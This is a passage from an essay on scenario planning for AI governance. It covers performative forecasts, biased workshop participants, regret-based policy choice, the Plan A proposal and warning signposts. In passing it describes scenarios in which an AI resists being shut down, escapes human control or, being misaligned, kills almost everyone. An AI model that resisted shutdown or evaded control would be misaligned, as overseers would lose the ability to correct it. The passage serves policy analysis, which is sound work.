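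But publishing an accurate forecast can make a race more likely. Suppose that governments that hear no forecast act as if the probability were 0.2. The true probability is then 0.32, and a confidential note to the minister giving that figure would be correct. If the ministry instead published 0.5, the only figure that stays correct once public, it would raise the chance of a race from 32 to 50 per cent.

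If a high figure alarms governments into negotiating, the correct figure is again 0.5, but the revisions alternate below and above it: 0.2, 0.74, 0.31, 0.65, 0.38, 0.60. They take 16 steps to come within a percentage point of it. If governments again assumed 0.2 when no figure was published, the chance of a race would be 74 per cent, so publishing 0.5 would reduce it. Someone who knew only that the ministry had correctly published 0.5 could not tell whether publication had made a race more or less likely.

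Statistical models that people use to make decisions raise the same problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. For a single published probability judged by squared error, f must change by less than p does. Both of the ministry's straight lines meet this condition because their slopes are 0.6 and −0.8.

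A stable prediction need not have the smallest error. Count a race as 1 and no race as 0, and square the difference between that number and the published figure. When fear spreads, the expected error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

Publishing a forecast of p = 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, the largest for any forecast between 0 and 1. Publishing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.20, although both forecasts would be wrong. A forecaster rewarded only for small errors could therefore do well by announcing that a race was certain, which would raise its probability to 80 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, which means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

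In the threshold case, no published figure is correct. If the ministry publishes 0.8, governments act and the probability falls to 0.1. If it publishes 0.1, they relax and the probability returns to 0.8. The 1954 argument doesn't apply because f jumps, and jumps may be common in politics, where a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites an objection of this kind from Henshel, who thought that people's reactions are so seldom continuous that the theorem rarely applies.

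Uncertainty about the threshold can smooth out the jump, but it doesn't help much. If the ministry knows only that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, then f(p) = 0.8 − 3.5(p − 0.4) in that range. This equals p at about 0.49, so a correct figure now exists, but the ministry can't reach it by revising because reactions change too sharply with the published figure. Starting from 0.48, it would publish 0.52, 0.38 and 0.8, and then alternate between 0.1 and 0.8.

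Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average even when reactions to them change abruptly. With the threshold at exactly 0.5, the ministry could publish 0.49 with probability 0.56 and 0.50 otherwise. Over many repetitions, both the average forecast and the frequency of races would be about 0.49. But a race would follow 80 per cent of the forecasts of 0.49 and 10 per cent of the forecasts of 0.50, so readers would learn almost nothing from the published figure. Perdomo shows more generally that such forecasts can be as inaccurate as any available. The ministry will in any case face this race only once.

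Most scenario workshops publish stories without probabilities, but a story can have the same effect if it makes readers think a race more likely.

### When "inconsistent" means "we would not do it"

Four of the 22 configurations that survived in the ministry's morphological table included full mutual inspection. Suppose an official from the foreign ministry had been on the panel and had ruled out inspections both with two host states and with three or more, because her government would never let foreigners into its laboratories. Those two judgements would have removed all four configurations and one of the ministry's four stories.

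Her reason for excluding inspections is a policy that a minister could reverse, and none of Ritchey's three reasons for an exclusion quite covers it. Inspections contradict no definition, nothing known about the world prevents them, and she is not making the normative claim that they would be bad. If the note-taker records the policy as an impossibility, the minister will later read a table that contains no future with inspections and conclude that there is no point in offering any, even though the table omits them only because of the policy.

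The pair should therefore stay in the table, with a note of who refuses and on what conditions. The facilitator can ask whether the official's government would still refuse if the other state opened its sites first, and who could overrule her. Cross-impact balance has the same difficulty. When someone who would negotiate an agreement scores how strongly a race promotes it, the score is partly a statement of policy.

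Several of the nine parameters in the Centre for Future Generations table are decisions of this sort, including the multilateral agreement and the release of powerful open-weight models. A factor that the Centre set aside as "upstream" is an even clearer example. A company whose AI crosses a danger threshold in its own safety policy is in theory obliged to pause, but the Centre noted large uncertainty about whether the company would find a way to carry on. The company's leaders could resolve much of that uncertainty by deciding what they would do, but the Centre's panel had no industry members to ask.

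Whether a parameter is a condition or a choice depends on who is looking at it.

| Parameter in the ministry's table | For the ministry's government | For a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Host states | Mostly a condition, though it can attract or deter developers | Partly a choice, since it decides where to train |
| Agreement | A choice, but only together with other governments | A condition, though it can lobby |
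| Weights of the best model | Mostly a condition, though it can set security rules | A choice if it publishes them, and partly a condition if someone steals them |

### Hiding plans and promoting futures

Participants with a stake may also misreport what they think. Suppose the head of a leading developer tells the ministry's panel that companies could never hold back without an agreement. The panel's notes would be the same whether he believes investors would replace any chief executive who tried, does not intend to hold back, or wants the ministry to think restraint is impossible so that nobody asks him for it.

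Officials have similar temptations. An official who wants a larger budget gains from making a foreign programme look more advanced than it is. One whose government is planning a secret programme has a reason to call such programmes far-fetched. Teams in *Intelligence Rising* often hid what they were doing, even though only a game was at stake. Real executives also have trade secrets to protect, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another.

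A workshop spreads claims about the future, as a published report does. If two rival developers attend and one says that nobody could risk pausing, the other learns, or thinks it has learned, something about a competitor. Sixteen decision-makers may react more strongly to that remark than a million readers would to a report.

Bojer and Winter (2024), in *Transformative scenarios*, describe a ground rule for groups divided by strong interests. Participants may explore what could happen but may not advocate what should happen, and the facilitator points out any lapse. The rule works against open lobbying but less well against the executive, because it allows statements like "that could never happen". A mixed group is a better defence. Bojer and Winter report that when one participant calls something implausible, another will sometimes answer that it is already happening in their community.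 In an AI workshop, that reply might come from a former employee of the company or an inspector in the nuclear industry.

Private written answers also help, especially if people describe their rivals' behaviour as well as their own. If all ten developers in a survey say they would keep to a pause, but eight say that most of the others would break it, then either those eight misjudge their competitors or some of the ten have misdescribed themselves. The ministry can't tell which from the survey, but it has a reason not to take the ten promises at face value. A company gives better evidence by letting inspectors into one of its sites now, because that places a burden on it that a promise doesn't.

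### Do race scenarios encourage races?

A race scenario could speed up a race by convincing a government that its rival will not stop, or by showing investors how much the winner stands to gain. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, adds resignation as another way, since people who think failure is certain may stop trying to prevent it. Forecasts can also become targets. The usual example is Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, which the chip industry came to use as a timetable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites it when discussing how AI forecasts may affect funding.

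*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the obvious test case. Its story splits into two endings when the leading American company finds signs that its AI is misaligned while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, makes its AI safer and still reaches superintelligence before China.

Officials may remember the close rival and forget the misaligned AI. The story is detailed and gives dates for its events, which can make one possible sequence feel like the expected one. Even in the better ending, the United States keeps its lead, so a reader could conclude that safety depends on getting ahead first.

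Defenders of the scenario have good replies. AI companies were competing hard before anyone published it. The fork in the story shows that the outcome depends on a decision, and nobody wins in the ending where the company keeps racing. Governments also can't prepare for a danger that nobody is willing to describe. And if the scenario frightens governments into negotiating, it makes a race less likely and so works as Merton's suicidal prophecy.

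These replies are most convincing to readers who accept the whole argument. A reader who believes the timetable but doubts that AI could escape human control may see only a valuable technology and a competitor who wants it. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, some players mainly feared falling behind China and others mainly feared the technology, which suggests that both kinds of reader exist.

If the two kinds had equal influence and reacted as in the ministry's first two cases, their combined reaction would be

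f = ½(0.2 + 0.6p) + ½(0.9 − 0.8p) = 0.55 − 0.1p

The published figure would then hardly matter, since raising it from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a race only from 55 to 45 per cent. That conclusion is probably too reassuring, because one or two determined governments are enough to start a race, so the readers who want to speed up may have an influence out of proportion to their number.

According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, a public forecast is most likely to fulfil itself when its readers also determine the outcome and no competing signal dominates. The first condition fits AI well, because a few companies and governments matter most. The second fits less well, because developers can watch each other's products, hiring and chip orders, and governments have intelligence services. A scenario therefore probably has most influence on beliefs about things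 that are harder to observe, such as whether a rival would stop if offered a fair deal.

Scenarios influence other scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations used the computing projections in *AI 2027* as an upper limit in most years, and chose growth rates of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year partly by comparison with the rate of 3.4 in *AI 2027*. Two members of the AI Futures Project also reviewed the Centre's scenarios. An official who finds that the two sets agree about the pace of progress has therefore not found two independent opinions.

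None of this shows that a race scenario has changed what a company or government did. An experiment could at least measure whether such scenarios change what officials say they would do. Researchers could give some officials a scenario that ends in a race, some the same story with both endings, and some a neutral briefing of equal length. They could then ask each group how much it would spend on catching up and what inspections it would accept. Until someone runs such a test, the claims that race scenarios encourage races and that they prevent them are both plausible but unproven.

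### Writing choices as choices

The simplest remedy is to list conditions and choices separately. In the ministry's table, the number of host states and the fate of the weights combine into nine sets of conditions. Officials test the three forms of agreement under each set, leaving out impossible combinations. They can then consider what signing would achieve instead of judging whether their own government's signature is plausible.

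This works less well as more of the important people attend. When both governments and all the leading developers are in the room, the group controls nearly every political condition. The conditions outside its control are mostly technical, such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run or how hard it is to align a powerful system. Those questions deserve more of the group's time than the likelihood of a treaty, because its members could agree to one themselves.

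Scenarios can also be conditional on decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 per cent chance of some event doesn't tell a decision-maker whether any particular action would change it. They recommend asking how the outlook differs under different investments or diplomatic strategies, and *Save 2050* likewise favours statements of the form "if no action is taken, then". Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a race at 0.2 with an agreement and 0.7 without one. If q is the chance of an agreement, the overall chance of a race is

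0.2q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.5q

Publishing a single figure of 0.5 would hide the assumption that q is 0.4. The two conditional figures don't require a value for q, which governments will decide, and they show those governments how much difference their decision makes.

Conditional scenarios also have weaknesses. Journalists may report only the frightening branch. Interested parties can write the conditions to suit themselves, as when a company presents "if you regulate us, China wins" as a neutral scenario. The figure of 0.7 can also influence what happens, because a government that reads it may start preparing for the race it expects if talks fail.

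### A round on reactions to publication

Organisers can look for such effects before they publish. Once the scenarios are drafted, the ministry could run a 45-minute exercise in which small teams play a rival government, a developer, an investor and a newspaper. Each team reads the scenarios and writes down what it would do differently as a result. The facilitator then asks whether each scenario could still happen as written. If one couldn't, the group revises it and the teams read it again. This gives a rough idea of f(p) without any numbers.

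A day usually allows only two rounds, and these may be inconclusive. If the rival government relaxes after one draft and panics after the next, the group may be in something like the threshold case, where publishing any single account makes it wrong. The ministry would then do better to describe the reaction itself, for example by saying that governments are likely to act only once a race looks probable, and that this may be too late. The teams' reactions are also guesses, and a developer playing itself can misreport its reaction as easily as its plans.

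Keeping the scenarios confidential avoids public reactions, but it also prevents outsiders from criticizing the scenarios and correcting mistakes. It also doesn't affect what participants have already heard from one another. A leak might alarm a rival more than open publication would, because secret plans look more serious.

### Influence as the aim

Some facilitators accept that participants will change the future and design the exercise with that in mind. Bojer and Winter describe one such approach, *transformative scenarios*, in which a group drawn from all parts of a divided organisation or society writes scenarios to influence what happens. Members are chosen for what they can do as well as what they know. Adam Kahane first used the approach in South Africa during the transition from apartheid.

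In 1991 and 1992, 22 South Africans from the political left, business, trade unions and universities met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch, with Kahane, who came from Shell, as facilitator. Their four scenarios followed from three questions. In Ostrich, the government keeps its head in the sand and the parties reach no settlement. In Lame Duck, they settle, but the transition is slow and indecisive. In Icarus, a new government moves fast but spends more than the economy can sustain. In Flight of the Flamingos, the new government also moves fast, but its policies are sustainable and everyone rises slowly together.

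South Africans would decide all of these questions, and some of those who would decide them took part in the Mont Fleur exercise. Shell's scenarios had described for managers what might happen to the company, while the Mont Fleur scenarios described for politicians what might follow from their own decisions, including decisions popular with their supporters.

Mont Fleur has a reputation for helping steer South Africa away from Icarus. Trevor Manuel, one of the participants, became finance minister in 1996, and the government followed cautious budget policies. But it also inherited debt and needed foreign investors, so it might well have been cautious anyway. The scenarios were not neutral either, since one of the four was plainly the future to aim for. Anyone who wanted faster public spending could reasonably have seen Icarus as an argument against it.

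Later cases have a similar gap in the evidence. Bojer and Winter, who work for the firm that runs these processes, report that relationships between opponents improved among education leaders in Brazil and among Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Their evidence is mainly participants' testimony and the facilitators' own observations. The Brazilian participants had to write the risks of their own preferred policies into the scenarios, which is a useful exercise for anyone who already favours one future. Bojer and Winter concede that turning several imagined futures into action is a major challenge, especially when people still disagree about which one they want.

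The approach also takes a lot of time. In Brazil, 41 people attended four residential workshops of two or three days each over 12 months, or 8 to 12 days per person. Participants in Cyprus each gave about 15 days. Bojer and Winter warn that groups without this much time risk producing superficial scenarios that reinforce what they already believed. The heads of AI companies are unlikely to spare 15 days, and Sarma and colleagues note that some of them expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

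South Africans also had to share a country whatever happened, which gave opponents a reason to look for a future they could all accept. A developer or government that expects to win an AI race has less reason to do so. And if leaders of a few companies and two governments did agree on a future, most of the people it affected would have been absent from the discussions. Organizers of an exercise meant to influence the future therefore need a better justification for who chose the participants than organizers of an exploratory exercise do.

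## Turning the results into a plan and keeping it current

By now the ministry has four scenarios, notes from its role-plays and a record of who disagreed with whom. The official who asked for the exercise still has to draft a plan for the inspectorate.

### Scoring the options in every future

She starts by listing the ministry's options. It could wait, build emergency capacity (engineers on call, legal powers ready to use and procedures that staff have rehearsed), or impose binding limits on training runs now. To keep the example small, she tests these options in three futures, in which AI progress stalls, stays steady or becomes very fast. The panel scores how well the country would fare under each option in each future, from 0 to 10.

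*Regret* is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. The table gives it in brackets.

| | Stalled | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Build emergency capacity | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Binding limits now | 4 (5) | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 5 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is emergency capacity. Emergency capacity is the best choice in only one future, but it is never much worse than the best choice in the others. Planners call such an option *robust*. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the ministry can apply it even though its advisers disagree about the odds.

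However, the result does depend on the scores. Emergency capacity wins only if it scores more than 3 in the fast future. At 3 it ties with binding limits, and below that it loses. The result also depends on which options are listed, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a state takeover of the leading developers, which scores 0, 1 and 10. Its largest regret is 9, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score in the fast future to 10, which raises the largest regret of emergency capacity to 5 and leaves it tied with binding limits.

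### Options that change the odds

Regret compares options within one future at a time, so it leaves out any effect that an option has on which future arrives. If the three futures are equally likely, waiting averages 4.7, emergency capacity 6.3 and binding limits 6.0. Now suppose that waiting itself encourages a race, because developers see that nobody will stop them, and the odds become 0.1 for stalled, 0.2 for steady and 0.7 for fast progress. Waiting then averages

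0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.9

Every score and every regret in the table stays the same.

Waiting was already the worst option, so the omission does no harm here. But if emergency capacity had the same effect, because developers felt free to move faster once they knew the state could step in, its average would drop to 5.6, below the 6.0 for binding limits at equal odds. The rule would still select it, because its largest regret would still be 3.

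The official can correct for this by also asking the panel which future each option would make more likely if the ministry chose it. Rough answers are enough to show whether the choice is safe. She also has to make sure that panel members score how well the country fares, not how useful the option is. Otherwise they will mark down limits that prevent a dangerous race, because the limits seem unnecessary when there is no race.

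### Robust options for Europe

The most thorough use of this approach for AI is the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* (2026), which tests policies for Europe against the think tank's own five scenarios. Seven staff members each rated more than 40 options for urgency, political tractability and difficulty on three-point scales, noted how each option would perform in every scenario, and chose a personal top ten. This process narrowed the list to twenty options. If at least three raters saw a serious downside in particular scenarios, the staff flagged the option as potentially controversial but didn't necessarily drop it.

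The written assessments are more informative than the scores because they give reasons that a minister can challenge. For example, a partnership with countries such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom would be essential in an arms race, when either superpower could isolate the partner countries one by one. It would be only moderately valuable if AI systems took over their own development, because diplomacy would be too slow.

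The selection has two weaknesses. The Centre for Future Generations favoured options that help in several scenarios, so a measure that is vital in one scenario but useless in the others could easily drop out. Fire insurance would score badly by that standard because it helps only after a fire. A ministry that selects this way should keep a short second list of cheap measures against its worst scenario. The Centre's staff also rated each option separately, although they warn readers not to pick and choose because some options depend on others. For example, a joint European research centre for AI would need the computing sites proposed in another recommendation. Rating packages of options would have tested these dependencies directly.

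A related approach is to choose only policies that would be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely, as Fist, Khan and colleagues do in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In the ministry's table, this keeps regret small in the stalled column, but the measures may not be enough in the fast one.

### Writing the policy into a story

A score of 5 for emergency capacity in the fast future rests on many unstated assumptions. The AI Futures Project's 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a way to expose them. The policy's proposer writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor has acted in its own interest. If the story reaches a good ending only through a lucky accident or an unusually cooperative rival, the policy has a problem.

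The ministry's story might begin on a Tuesday, when a developer notices odd traffic from the servers that hold its best model. The inspectorate's duty officer sends two engineers. The developer's lawyers want a warrant, the court can hear the case on Thursday, and the weights are gone by Wednesday night. So the plan needs an entry order that a judge can approve in advance. The official then considers how the developer would respond to such an order. It might report less or report later, so the plan also needs a duty to report within hours, with a penalty large enough to deter violations. If emergency capacity without these powers would score only 2 in the fast future, its largest regret rises to 6 and binding limits become the better choice.

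The AI Futures Project found a gap of this kind in its own work. Its writers wanted the United States and China in their story to agree to a pause before AI became superhuman at coding. They then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

The post gives legal liability for AI companies as an example of a policy that fails, because the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect the decision at the fork in *AI 2027*, where the leading company must either stop a possibly misaligned AI or risk losing control of it. The post acknowledges that someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could write a different story in which liability does help. So a single story mostly tests whether a policy suits the danger its writer had in mind. Scrutiny therefore works best after the scoring, with one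 story for each future in which the preferred option scored badly. The post also warns that great detail makes a story seem more likely than it is.

### A plan written out to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own policy scenario, *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, its recommendations for governments. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips together and move existing chips to data centres that each side can audit. The plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

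According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, but has other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. Planners can therefore use the scenario to test whether China would accept the deal and keep to it, but not whether an American president would offer it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* is sceptical about world leaders in general, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which they suddenly set aside politics and self-interest.

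Because the plan is so specific, a critic could quickly find a way it might fail. During the slowdown, governments hold back software improvements but let the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that all those chips would still be there if the deal collapsed. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

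*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up from the project, gives the factor as about 6, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 3.5 and 8. Davidson's objection holds at both ends of that range. Over four tenfold increases, a factor of 3.5 makes the explosion 150 times faster, so that it takes between two and three days, and a factor of 8 makes it about 4,100 times faster, so that it takes two hours.

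Plan A tries to deter cheating by having the United States and China each keep their data centres where the other can destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American centres, but it would lose its own, and much of both economies would be lost too. It could instead join the race. Davidson would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. His best argument is that this keeps options open, because adding chips later is much easier than persuading people to destroy chip factories. But he accepts that progress through more chips is probably safer in other respects, because developers could use models whose reasoning humans can read.

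The follow-up post lists several scenarios worth writing next, including a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power. It also calls for competing plans at the same level of detail. The ministry could likewise ask anyone who objects to its draft for an equally detailed alternative.

### Giving each preparation an owner

Plans often fail after the workshop because no one in particular is responsible for carrying them out. *AI Preparedness* names an implementer for its options, but for a unified capital market it names the European Commission and the member states, which spreads responsibility across 28 bodies. Its summary and conclusion each list six very urgent options, but only four appear on both lists. Hiring AI experts is on the summary's list but not the conclusion's, so a minister who read only the conclusion might put it off.

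Role-plays also produce lists of preparations. In a report on AI loss of control, Smith and colleagues draw on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, and list the capabilities and playbooks (written procedures for a type of crisis) that players thought necessary. Because players don't have to pay for what they ask for, the ministry should estimate what each item would cost and ask what it would give up to afford it.

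Each remaining item needs a named person, a deputy, a budget, a date and a place in the ministry's normal calendar. Ramirez and colleagues report that Fazer, the Finnish food company, had learned that managers too easily put scenarios aside. It therefore expected each of its businesses to say, during the annual strategy round, what it would address under every scenario. For the ministry, the equivalent is the yearly budget request.

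### Setting signposts

Some preparations are too expensive to start now but would take too long if started in a crisis. The people responsible for them can decide when to begin by watching for *signposts*, which are observable events or measurements, chosen in advance, that show which scenario the world is moving towards.

| Signpost | Who checks it | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent completes month-long research projects unaided in at least half of independent tests | Chief engineer | Second round of hiring |
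| A developer confirms that an outsider has copied its best model | Duty officer | The emergency entry order, the same day |
| Two host states each open one site to the other's inspectors | Head of international work | Training for foreign inspections |
| No developer improves on the agreed tests for 12 months | Finance director | A review of the emergency budget |

A good signpost is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose the ministry thinks steady progress is twice as likely as fast progress, and expects the research result in 80 per cent of fast futures and 20 per cent of steady ones. Seeing that result would multiply the odds of fast progress by four, making it twice as likely as steady progress. A record-breaking new data centre, expected in 90 per cent of fast futures and 80 per cent of steady ones, would barely change the odds.

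A signpost also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's abilities in cybersecurity at five months. If the inspectorate needs 15 months to recruit and train a response team, those abilities will double three times in that period, so the signpost should be set at an eighth of the level the team has to deal with. Officials tend to set it at the dangerous level, so the team arrives late.

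Publishing a signpost can change behaviour. If a developer knows that a certain test result will bring inspectors, it may avoid taking the test. The ministry can reduce this problem by having someone other than the developer run the tests and by watching two unrelated measures for each future.

### Three thresholds in autumn 2026

The yes-or-no definitions in the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 scenarios can also serve as signposts. The three below matter greatly for an inspectorate, and none has clearly been met.

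| Threshold | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents could speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold | Outsiders can't know | Controlled trials inside companies, with published results |
| At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI development | Not met | A treaty or equivalent in force |
| Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | Not confirmed | Disclosure of the training run by the developer |

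The first threshold concerns the whole research process, not only coding. Suppose writing code takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8. Even instant coding would give no more than 2. To reach 3, AI has to take over or greatly speed up at least two-thirds of the work, including deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't show that a company has reached the threshold.

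Fist and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this will speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. They ask AI companies to publish what they know about the trend, as OpenAI did with details of GPT-3's training in 2020. Even full records of how companies use AI might miss capabilities that the Centre for Future Generations counts, because it includes those that nobody has deployed.

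The second threshold is the easiest to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty, but it is only a proposal. It concedes that the United States would lose its lead by signing and risk leaks through inspections. According to Semafor, Beijing wants to set up a global organisation for AI cooperation, but this would not by itself restrict anyone's training runs. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to binding AI regulation and treats a treaty with China as something the United States might want one day.

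A plain "not met" would have looked the same whether talks had collapsed or a signature was a week away. The ministry should break the threshold into steps, such as formal talks, a trial inspection, an agreed text and ratification. If its own government would be one of the 20, the ministry should also remember that it is partly monitoring its own government's actions.

The Centre's baseline for the open-weights threshold of 10²⁷ training operations was the training run for Grok 3, which used a little under half that number. A downloaded model doesn't show how many operations its training used. A common rule of thumb estimates the number by multiplying the parameters that the model uses at a time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but only the developer knows the number of tokens. A model that uses 100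 billion parameters at a time would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If its developer reported 40 trillion, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. The rule leaves out much of the later training in which models learn by trial and error, so it can underestimate the total. The ministry should therefore record this threshold as unconfirmed, not as a "no".

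It should also ask whether 10²⁷ operations is still the right threshold. The Centre chose it as a sign that dangerous abilities had become public, but also points out that capability doesn't depend on computation alone, partly because training methods improve. A model trained with far fewer operations could give a criminal everything the scenario warned about. Testing each new open-weight model on the tasks that worry the ministry would be a better signpost, and it wouldn't depend on what developers disclose.

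### When to revise and when to start again

According to the Centre for Future Generations, even one or two months can substantially change the projected course of AI. Özcan and colleagues spent eight months on their scenarios and published them on 10 July 2025, about three months after they stopped adding new material, so by their own estimate the course could have changed before anyone read them. Fazer used a method designed for speed and still needed two months to produce a set of scenarios. A ministry that started again after every important development would therefore never finish its plan.

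The planning group can revise its scenarios as long as its table can still describe what has happened, and start again when it can't. The group reviews the signposts for an hour every month, but acts immediately on urgent ones, such as a confirmed theft.

Most months will call for small changes. If events arrive later than in the scenarios but in the same order, the ministry only has to move the dates. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how to make a larger change. It reworks *AI 2027* by giving the leading company two close American rivals and having its AI resist being shut down. It keeps the same timeline because changing too much at once would make it hard to tell what caused the new outcome. It also changes some smaller assumptions, including how competent the government is, so the two main changes can't explain every difference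 between the stories.

When the value of a parameter becomes clear, the ministry can cross out the configurations that no longer apply. If there will clearly be exactly two host states, 8 of its 22 configurations remain, and these still place very different demands on the inspectorate. The official then rescores the options. Binding limits have a higher average score than emergency capacity whenever the chance of fast progress is greater than the chance of a stall plus a third of the chance of steady progress. If all three outcomes are equally likely, emergency capacity scores higher. If new evidence then lowers the chance of a stall to 0.1, with steady progress at 0.5 and fast progress at 0.4, binding limits score higher, by 6.6 to 6.2, even though fast progress has become only slightly more likely.

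Three events should make the ministry start again:

- Something happens that the group had ruled out, such as full mutual inspection while the best model's weights are public, or that fits none of the states in the table.
- The remaining configurations all call for the same action. If there are two host states and the weights are public, only two configurations are left, and the inspectorate would do much the same in both.
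- The decision has changed. Once the minister has imposed binding limits, scenarios that helped her choose between limits and waiting are of little use for deciding how to enforce them.

By this rule, GO-Science was right to build new scenarios instead of revising the 2023 set, because the old table of scenarios had no place for a country with heavy AI use but few job losses. It published the new scenarios on 15 June 2026. Officials who had already tested a policy against the old set would have to test it again.

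## Testing whether an exercise improved judgement

The ministry has now spent several weeks of officials' time on workshops, tables and role-plays, and its finance director could reasonably ask what it gained. An exercise might improve forecasts, widen the range of possibilities people consider, lead to better decisions, or help people agree and work together. It can easily do one of these without the others.

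Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a role-play that produced an accurate forecast which went unused. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how generators would behave after the government split up a state-owned rival, so its executives played the generators' managers in simulated trading. The executives ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs about the market. One of Contact's managers later said that the role-play had foretold the future, as the company found out "to our cost". *Role Playing*, a 2001 chapter by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, describes a similar case. High-ranking American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail, but the president and his advisers chose one anyway. Supporters of role-play selected both examples, so the examples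 provide little evidence of how often the method is right.

| Possible benefit | What would measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts | Probabilities written down in advance and scored against events | Questions about events the forecasters themselves decide |
| Wider awareness | Dangers and options that each person lists alone, before and after | Everyone listing whatever happened in the game |
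| Better decisions | Choices in a new case, judged by people who don't know who made them | A sound choice that turns out badly through bad luck |
| Agreement and working relations | Private rankings of the options, and how readily departments help one another months later | Agreement on a poor plan |

Some of these benefits can conflict. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* describes an experiment in which some groups had to argue, either by defending opposing plans or by having one half attack the other half's proposal. Members of these groups thought they had questioned assumptions better and reached better recommendations than members of groups that simply sought a consensus. But Goodwin and Wright warn that such conflict can make it harder for a group to work together later unless someone manages it sensitively. Participants may enjoy an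 exercise in which nobody challenged the plan.

### Role-players against game theorists

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Armstrong and from Kesten Green, who compared ways of predicting decisions in real conflicts. Green gave everyone the same description of a conflict and the same list of possible outcomes. Some students chose the outcome they thought most likely. So did game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people with competing interests make choices. Other students played the people involved and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. Each role-playing group's decision counted as one forecast.

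Across the six conflicts in the 2002 study, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the students working alone 28 per cent. Choosing at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Some commentators suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study, bringing the total to eight. The game theorists did better on these three, scoring 39 per cent, but the role-players scored 63 per cent.

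| Conflict | Random choice | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
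| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts what to expect, the median guesses favoured the game theorists, at 50 per cent against 40 per cent for the role-players.

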